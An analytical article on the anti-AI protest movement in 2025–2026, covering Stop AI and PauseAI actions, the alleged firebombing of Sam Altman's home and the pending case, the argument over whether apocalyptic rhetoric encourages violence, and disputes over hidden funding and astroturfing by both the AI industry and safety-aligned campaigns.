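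The jury rejected Kaufmyn's necessity defence, according to David Krueger, the Montreal AI professor, in NDTV's *First AI Protester Sent To Jail Tells OpenAI, Anthropic And Meta*. Such a defence usually fails if the defendant had a lawful alternative, and the police had offered Kaufmyn one a few feet away, so the verdict doesn't mean that the jurors thought the danger was imaginary.

Krueger said Kaufmyn could go down in history as "the Rosa Parks of AI risk". Parks's refusal to give up her seat helped start a mass bus boycott in Montgomery, Alabama. About 20 protesters came to the press conference on Kaufmyn's sentence, and Gazetteer SF says Stop AI has struggled to win support in San Francisco. Kaufmyn said the group was turning its attention from AI executives to the city's legislators.

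### Thirty days without food

On 1 September 2025 Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco, living on vitamins and electrolytes for 30 days. A few days after he started, Michaël Trazzi, who later helped to organise the 2026 march in San Francisco, began his own hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's headquarters in London. Gazetteer SF describes Reichstadter as a member of Stop AI, but Morgan writes that he had left the group in August after internal disputes.

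Business Insider, Futurism and The Verge covered the strikes, but neither company responded. A hunger strike endangers only the striker, so it avoids the main objection to blocking a door. It is also easier for a company to ignore, because its staff can still get to work.

### The disappearance of Sam Kirchner

Stop AI's early slogans were blunt, including a banner that read "AI Will Kill Us All". In autumn 2025 the group elected a new leader, Matthew Hall, who goes by Yakko, and began to talk about more than extinction. Hall thought people who get too scared "just kind of shut down". Kirchner apparently saw the change as a retreat and, according to Morgan, stormed out of a planning meeting in November.

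One of Stop AI's leaders said Kirchner had punched him in an argument about the organisation. The group expelled Kirchner, who disappeared a few days later. Other members feared he might attack OpenAI, so Stop AI warned the company and the police. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices. No attack followed, and Kirchner was still missing in July 2026.

Nobody can tell whether the warning prevented anything, because Kirchner may never have planned an attack. Stop AI had to decide whether to raise the alarm without knowing his intentions, and doing so was sure to bring bad publicity to a group that calls non-violence "the only answer".

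### The attack on Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a firebomb at Altman's home in San Francisco. It set fire to a gate and injured nobody. Later that morning, police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters. He pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May, according to AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026).

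| What police or prosecutors allege or suspect | Evidence they have described | Response or status by July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| He threw the firebomb | security video | not-guilty plea |
| He threatened to burn down OpenAI's offices and kill people inside | video and the account of security staff | not-guilty plea |
| He meant to kill Altman | a document he was carrying | the defence says he was psychotic and had no desire to harm |
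| He may have had help | a woman's phone call to his hotel | in June, police were still trying to identify her |

*Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026), a sworn statement by an FBI agent, contains the most detailed allegations. It was written to show probable cause, meaning enough reason to arrest and charge someone, a much lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt. A document under Moreno-Gama's name allegedly said that he had "killed /attempted to kill" Altman, listed the names and addresses of AI executives and investors, and discussed "our impending extinction". It also allegedly said that anyone who urges others to kill must "lead by example".

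The evidence of an accomplice is much weaker. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that the woman phoned two days before the attack to ask for a late checkout on Moreno-Gama's behalf. A friend or relative who knew nothing of any plan could have made the same call.

Moreno-Gama faces eight state charges, including two counts of attempted murder, according to Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO’s home*. The charges carry penalties ranging from 19 years to life. Federal prosecutors have also charged him with damaging property using explosives and possessing an unregistered firearm. Federal law defines "firearm" to include incendiary devices, so the second charge doesn't imply that he had a gun.

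The defence mainly disputes his intent and state of mind. His lawyer, Diamond Ward, called the case "a property crime at best" in Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). She also said he had been publicly advocating peaceful measures against the dangers of AI. On 8 July the court heard that he had a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, in which a defendant receives treatment instead of ordinary prosecution. Rodríguez (2026), in *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, reports that the defence was not seeking diversion for the time being. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, at which prosecutors would have to show enough evidence for a trial. No court had found him guilty at that stage.

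Moreno-Gama had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's Discord server, which is open to the public. The messages suggest he was interested in PauseAI, but their number doesn't show that anyone there knew about or encouraged an attack.

Within three days of the firebombing, someone in a passing car also fired a gun at Altman's home. Police were still investigating on 20 April, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman House Attack Case* (2026). Unless they establish a motive, the shooting isn't evidence about people who fear AI.

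Altman published a photo of his husband and young son after the firebombing, hoping to evoke empathy. He suggested that a negative profile of him in The New Yorker that week might have contributed to the attack. He also wrote that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified", according to SFist's *20-Year-Old Texas Man Accused of Firebombing Sam Altman's House Enters Not Guilty* (2026).

### Does apocalyptic language encourage violence?

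In *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, Abrams (2026) argues that talk of an AI apocalypse may be making political violence worse, because people who think the end is near will take greater risks to prevent it and may feel that ordinary moral rules no longer apply. Abrams sees an example in Moreno-Gama, who had told podcast journalists before the attack that AI would probably cause human extinction.

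Most of the language Abrams quotes comes from the industry. Altman told a Senate subcommittee that he feared causing "significant harm to the world", and Elon Musk has called AI a fundamental risk to civilisation. The public would still hear these warnings even if every campaign group softened its slogans.

Besides Moreno-Gama, Abrams relies mainly on the cases of Ted Kaczynski, who carried out a bombing campaign against industrial society for nearly 20 years, and the Zizians, a cult-like group linked to six deaths. Kaczynski's campaign ended in the 1990s, so today's warnings about AI can't have influenced him. The Zizians' leader, Ziz LaSota, came out of the rationalist community and, according to Abrams, embraced violence as a way to stop AI. But Abrams doesn't show that any of the six deaths resulted from an attempt to stop AI.

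The article also compares fear of AI with the apocalyptic beliefs of Islamic State and white supremacists. Those movements tell their followers to kill, but PauseAI and Stop AI forbid violence. The comparison shows that apocalyptic belief can help justify violence, but not that it leads to violence when leaders forbid it.

A bigger problem is that Abrams starts with violent people and looks back at what they believed. To find out whether a belief makes violence more likely, a researcher would have to compare the rate of violence among all believers, including those who never hurt anyone, with the rate among everyone else. Abrams cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40% of Americans thought they were living in the end times. That is more than 100 million people, and almost none of them have attacked anyone because of it. The 27% of registered voters who told The Argument that AI was likely to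 end humanity also represent tens of millions of people.

But even a very rare effect could be serious. If warnings about extinction reached 100 million people and led one in 50 million to attempt murder, there would be two attempts, enough to worry about but far too few for a survey to detect. So the peacefulness of most believers doesn't refute Abrams's argument, though the known cases are too few to confirm it.

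Moreno-Gama's case is particularly hard to interpret because his lawyer says he had acute psychosis. If he did carry out the attack, he might have fixated on any frightening idea while ill, and calmer language about AI might only have changed his target. Or believing that particular executives were about to get everyone killed might have given him a reason to act that he would not otherwise have had.

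### How campaigners reply

Campaigners condemned the attack. This gives would-be attackers less reason to expect their approval, but it doesn't address Abrams's argument, which is about the unintended effects of campaigners' rhetoric.

Their stronger reply is that people should not withhold a true warning because someone might react to it violently. Abrams partly agrees, calling it "absolutely necessary" for AI leaders to be open about the risks, but asks them to base what they say on "facts and not fear". That advice is little help to someone like Anthropic's Evan Hubinger, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, because if he is right, the facts themselves are frightening.

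Speakers can choose how they describe their opponents. When Reichstadter ended his hunger strike, he wrote of a "malignant conspiracy against the safety and security of the human race". Unlike the claim that AI could kill everyone, which is about a technology, talk of a conspiracy gives listeners someone to hate. Campaigners could leave it out and still describe the risk from AI in full.

A belief that AI will cause extinction isn't a good argument for violence. Several companies in more than one country are building advanced AI, and killing one executive would not stop them. It would probably also make politicians less willing to meet anyone who shared the killer's fears.

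Campaigners add that organised peaceful action gives frightened people an alternative to violence. The two best-known cases show that this doesn't always work. Kirchner had helped to found a non-violent group before its members came to fear him, and Moreno-Gama, by his lawyer's account, had already been campaigning peacefully. News coverage doesn't show how often peaceful action helps, because nobody reports on a frightened person who went to a meeting and felt better. A group could study its effect by asking new members about their distress and their attitude to violence when they join, and again some months later.

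### Spotting a threat on an open server

Both groups limit what members may do in their name. PauseAI forbids even peaceful law-breaking, so its moderators have a simple reason to reject any talk of attacks. Stop AI permits blockades but not violence. It expelled Kirchner, one of its founders, and reported its fears about him to the police and the likely target.

Moderators of an open server have a harder task, because very few of the people who write something alarming will be dangerous. Suppose that one person on a server of 2,000 is planning violence. Suppose also that moderators have a 90% chance of flagging that person, and wrongly flag only 1% of everyone else, or about 20 people:

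chance that a flagged person is dangerous = 0.9 / (0.9 + 20) = 0.043, or about 4%

If the moderators reported everyone they flagged, they would give the police the names of about 20 harmless people and perhaps one dangerous one. Banning them instead would stop the moderators from seeing what the dangerous person wrote next. A sensible policy would be to report specific threats at once and have someone talk privately to people who only seem desperate.

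Stop AI had much more information when it reported Kirchner than a moderator would usually have from a stranger's 34 messages alone. Its members knew Kirchner, one of them said that Kirchner had hit him, and Kirchner had disappeared.

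## Undisclosed funding and accusations of fake grassroots campaigns

Lorenz and Johnston's *A Pro-AI Super PAC's Secret Meme Sockpuppets* links an X account called "Jonathan Doomer" to a group that campaigns for the AI industry, although the account looked like the work of an angry opponent of AI. Two weeks before the firebombing of Sam Altman's home, the account posted an image of an assault rifle with the words "we don't call 911".

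Astroturfing means presenting a paid or centrally directed campaign as a spontaneous one by ordinary people. Paying staff doesn't make a campaign fake, since trade unions pay organisers and their members still want higher wages. Four questions help to tell the difference:

- Who pays for the campaign?
- Does it tell the public who pays?
- Who chooses its demands and timing?
- Do people take part without pay?

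A campaign that hides its sponsor and has no unpaid supporters is astroturfing. If volunteers work for a cause with a secret donor, the public has good reason to ask what the donor wants, but the volunteers' support is still real.

### The meme accounts

Leading the Future, the AI industry's political fund, is a super PAC, which can raise unlimited sums for elections but must report its donors. Its sister nonprofit, Build American AI, can keep its donors' names private.

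Build American AI filed its founding papers in Nevada in July 2025. Ten days later, a page called "Doomers are dumb" appeared on X and began posting generic jokes about dating. In October, around the time Build American AI started campaigning in public, the page and another account, "Jonathan Doomer", began posting about AI on the same day. The two accounts also began arguing with each other, with "Jonathan Doomer" claiming to have quit a job to warn people about the technology.

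The shared date suggests that the two accounts were connected. Two days picked at random in October would match about once in 31 tries, although a big news story could also have prompted both accounts. The date is weaker evidence of who ran them. The ten-day gap in July and the change of subject in October fit Build American AI's timetable, but many other people started arguing about AI that autumn. A payment record or a contractor's admission would be much stronger evidence. Johnston also works for the Midas Project, a watchdog that investigates AI companies, so he is not neutral.

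Obsolete, a publication by a journalist who is writing a critical book about the industry, describes more of the posts. An account called "Jonathan Doomer" called supporters of AI "assimilated", predicted an apocalypse within 12 months and boasted of mailing dryer lint to technology companies to sabotage the cooling of their data centres. Another, "Doomers are dumb", attacked AI's critics with offensive memes. If the same people ran both accounts, they were making their opponents look dangerous while also mocking them. People associated with the super PAC had blamed this kind of inflammatory language for the attacks on Altman. Violent posts may not show what AI's opponents believe, since someone else may have written them.

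Obsolete quotes no reply from Leading the Future about the two accounts. The fund did respond to Johnston's earlier finding that Build American AI had paid a contractor that used AI "journalists" to smear critics of the industry. It said a vendor had used the platform without its knowledge and that it had stopped working with the vendor.

Another of Build American AI's campaigns is better documented because its recruiters approached Lorenz, a journalist who covers influencers. Marketing agencies were offering creators deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video that presented China's progress in AI as a threat. An employee of one agency, SM4, said the aim was to shift public debate subtly. AI safety groups also pay video creators, and viewers should be able to see who paid in both cases.

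OpenAI's involvement is disputed. Its president, Greg Brockman, gave Leading the Future $25 million, but the company says he gave it personally and that it has provided no funding itself. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, helped set up the fund but says he has no part in its daily work. Build American AI's director, Nathan Leamer, called OpenAI a funder in a text message to a Transformer reporter, but OpenAI denied being one. Dave Kasten, who works on AI policy in Washington, says congressional offices routinely treat the fund's wishes as OpenAI's. None of this shows that OpenAI knew about the meme accounts.

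### Irreplaceable's paid organisers

Irreplaceable launched on 28 August 2026 and describes itself as a "people-powered movement" of "everyday Americans". According to Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign*, the group offered organisers $2,000 a week to prepare student walkouts at more than 100 colleges in October, with each organiser responsible for about a dozen campuses. Protos attributes the charge of astroturfing to an unnamed sceptic. It also mentions Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency fraudster who once supported effective altruism, without showing any link between him and Irreplaceable.

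Protos is right that Irreplaceable doesn't say who funds it. Irreplaceable asks for donations on its launch page but names no donors there. Its privacy page mentions an Education Fund and an Action Fund, but not where their money comes from. This is legal and common, since American law generally lets nonprofits keep donors' names private. Build American AI has the same protection.

There is also good evidence of a tie to the Center for AI Safety. The Atlantic identified Jeremy Ornstein as an Irreplaceable strategist who worked for the Center at the same time. The founder of an AI safety fellowship also described Irreplaceable as having originated at the Center, which is stronger evidence than one shared employee might be. The fellowship was almost certainly the Frame Fellowship, whose new group had the same number of members, and its founder had no obvious reason to invent an embarrassing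 connection. None of this shows that the Center funds or controls Irreplaceable. Protos also says that the founding staff came from climate groups such as the Sunrise Movement and 350.org, which would explain why the campaign was good at organising students.

Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* openly sets out the group's strategy, which is to turn existing anger about data centres, electricity bills and layoffs into political power, build a coalition in 2027, press candidates in 2028 and win binding federal rules by 1 January 2030. The launch page also lists preventing AI that poses "existential risks" among the group's aims, so students who joined because of concerns about jobs could have learned that it had a wider purpose. But readers can't judge the plan's claim to supporters, "They have the money. We have each other", without knowing who the donors are.

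The sums Protos reports are modest for a national campaign. Covering 100 campuses would take about nine organisers. If they all worked from the launch until the walkouts, a little over seven and a half weeks later, their pay would be:

9 × $2,000 × 7.6 = about $137,000

At the rate Build American AI's agencies offered, that would buy 27 TikTok videos. The estimate leaves out Irreplaceable's other staff and costs.

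### What happened on 20 October

Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* invited anyone to host an event and listed 22 partners, including the Sunrise Movement, Public Citizen, National Nurses United and Stop the AI Race. WTXL's *Florida A&M students join nationwide walkout* reported on the day that organisers expected more than 50 locations to take part, about half the number of colleges they had aimed for. UA.News' *В более чем 50 городах США прошли протесты против развития ИИ*, a Ukrainian report that relies on France 24, later put the number of cities at "more than 50". That figure may be a count or a repeat of the organisers' forecast.

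The Italian site TGcom24's *Prima "compagno di studi", oggi nemico* reported that thousands of students took part in 31 states, without giving a source for the figures. News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide 'AI freeze' walkout* (2026) reported that dozens turned out at one campus north of New York City. If 50 places each drew 20 to 60 people, the total would be 1,000 to 3,000, so "thousands" is possible but could easily be too high.

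Local groups used the day for their own causes. At Florida A&M, students working with Dream Defenders focused on surveillance. In Denver7's *Artificial Intelligence freeze walkouts hit Denver, Golden, and Fort Collins*, Genevieve Morrison, an engineering student who organised one of the walkouts, worried about cheating, the climate and jobs for programmers. The organiser in Denver wanted limits on data centres. Irreplaceable sponsored the walkouts nationally, but the Massachusetts AI Action Network sponsored the Boston rally, according to Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026). At that rally, the president of the state teachers' association asked for "schools, not screens", Boston 25 News' *From classrooms to State House* (2026) reported. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) covered another rally, held outside OpenAI's headquarters.

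None of the local reports mentions students receiving money to attend. If Irreplaceable had scripted the protests, the speakers would probably have talked more about extinction, since its walkout page listed many warnings from AI researchers and executives, several of them about AI killing everyone. Paid organisers may still have found many of the local leaders and persuaded them to act on the same day.

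Some students protested without a national organiser. A few dozen marched at San Diego State University on 20 October to demand that the state university system cancel its contract with OpenAI, and KPBS's *SDSU students call on university system to cancel contract with OpenAI* (2026) doesn't mention Irreplaceable. In November nearly 200 pupils walked out of an arts school in New Haven after it used AI to make a poster celebrating a student. That student and a friend planned the protest, according to WSHU's *New Haven students walk out over AI* (2026). Higher Ed Dive's *How to navigate AI adoption* describes student protests against AI at Columbia and Emory universities that spring, months before Irreplaceable existed. Irreplaceable may have made such protests larger and more coordinated, but it didn't create students' opposition to AI.

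### A donor inside the industry

Pull the Plug, the British group that disrupts industry events, told a reporter that its backer works in the AI industry and wants to stay anonymous. Formosa Deportiva adds that technology insiders fund several campaigns against the rapid development of AI.

The donor could be an employee who fears losing their job, which would be a good reason for secrecy. But an employee of one AI company might also benefit if protesters embarrass its competitors. Pull the Plug could reduce this suspicion without naming the donor if it published the size of the gift and any conditions, and said whether the donor works for a company it targets.

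| Campaign | Who pays | Is the payer public? | Who decides | Unpaid supporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two meme accounts | allegedly Build American AI | no | unknown | none known |
| Irreplaceable | unnamed donors; it also asks the public for money | no | national staff set the date and main demand; local hosts add their own | yes |
| Pull the Plug | an AI industry insider | only the donor's line of work | members plan protests; the donor's role is unknown | yes, about 300 members |
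| New Haven walkout | no sponsor reported | no sponsor reported | two students | nearly 200 |

If Lorenz and Johnston are right, the meme accounts are a clear case of astroturfing. Irreplaceable is better described as a professional campaign with real supporters and undisclosed donors. Its critics fairly object to the secrecy about donors and to a description of the group that omits its origins in the AI safety field. Pull the Plug has been more open than Irreplaceable about its funding, but the public still can't check whether the donor influences its choice of targets.

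### Can hidden money explain public worry?

In late 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, blamed "propaganda money", mostly from effective altruists, for turning Americans against the technology. His evidence, according to Fortune (2025), was a poll in which 83% of people in China but only 39% in the United States thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The poll doesn't show what caused this gap, and the Chinese government's promotion of AI may have contributed to it.

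Foreign governments may be trying to influence opinion too. In August 2026, X said that about 200 of the 200,000 suspected accounts it had found were suspected Chinese accounts posting against American data centres. The Axios headline *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026) goes well beyond this evidence, since 200 accounts could hardly explain why most voters dislike politicians who support data centres nearby. Elon Musk, who controls X, also has an AI company that builds data centres.

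Obsolete responded to people who thought Jacob Coxon's warning was part of a paid campaign by arguing that if money could buy over 100 million views in a day, the AI industry would have a much better image. This doesn't rule out paid promotion, but it is a good reason to doubt that spending alone can make the public believe something.

### Which side has more money?

According to published figures, the AI industry has far more money for elections than the groups opposing it. Riccardi reports in *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda before 2028* that Tomorrow Together spent $6.5 million in the 2026 midterms on candidates who wanted more regulation. Leading the Future has reported raising more than 11 times as much. The comparison is incomplete because Tomorrow Together was one of several groups opposing the industry, and because it compares money spent by one group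 with money raised by the other.

| Organisation | Documented sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | over $75 million raised; claims $140 million | elections |
| Tomorrow Together | $6.5 million spent | midterm candidates |
| Tomorrow Together | $1.1 million to start | research on how to talk to voters about AI |
| Future of Life Institute | $8 million | advertisements in five states |
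| Coefficient Giving | over $400 million in 2025 | AI safety grants |
| PauseAI UK | about £100,000 a year | running costs |

Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants also pay for research and training, so they are a poor measure of what campaigners have to spend. Critics of the field tend to cite such totals, which make AI safety look like the richer side. Protest groups receive very little by comparison. PauseAI UK had funding only until June 2026, and PauseAI's international organisation told supporters that its money would last only until October. Both were appealing for donations, so they had reason to stress their need, but the British group's budget is small.

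In *The Flood*, Leicht expects many employees of AI companies to become rich when their employers go public, and to spend some of the money on AI safety. He warns that too few organisations in Washington are ready to use it well. If most of it goes to a handful of established groups, it could provoke opponents and force one strategy on the whole field. Heavy spending by the industry has already led some candidates to avoid talking about AI.

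Leicht's main example is a bill by members of Congress Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte. It would have turned the strictest state laws on advanced AI into federal law, but overridden many other state laws. Prominent safety groups rejected it, and one ran advertisements against Trahan that didn't discuss the bill's safety measures. One of the advertisements ended with pictures of a candlelight vigil for dead children. Leicht admits that he liked the bill, and the groups had a reasonable case for waiting for a better one. He worries that politicians with new ideas will keep quiet if they expect the same treatment, and he wants donors to support a wider range of organisations.

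Small protest groups would face a different problem, because one gift could exceed all their other income. A donation of £1 million would cover PauseAI UK's current costs for ten years. Even if the group published the donor's name and refused any conditions, its staff would still know who was paying their salaries.
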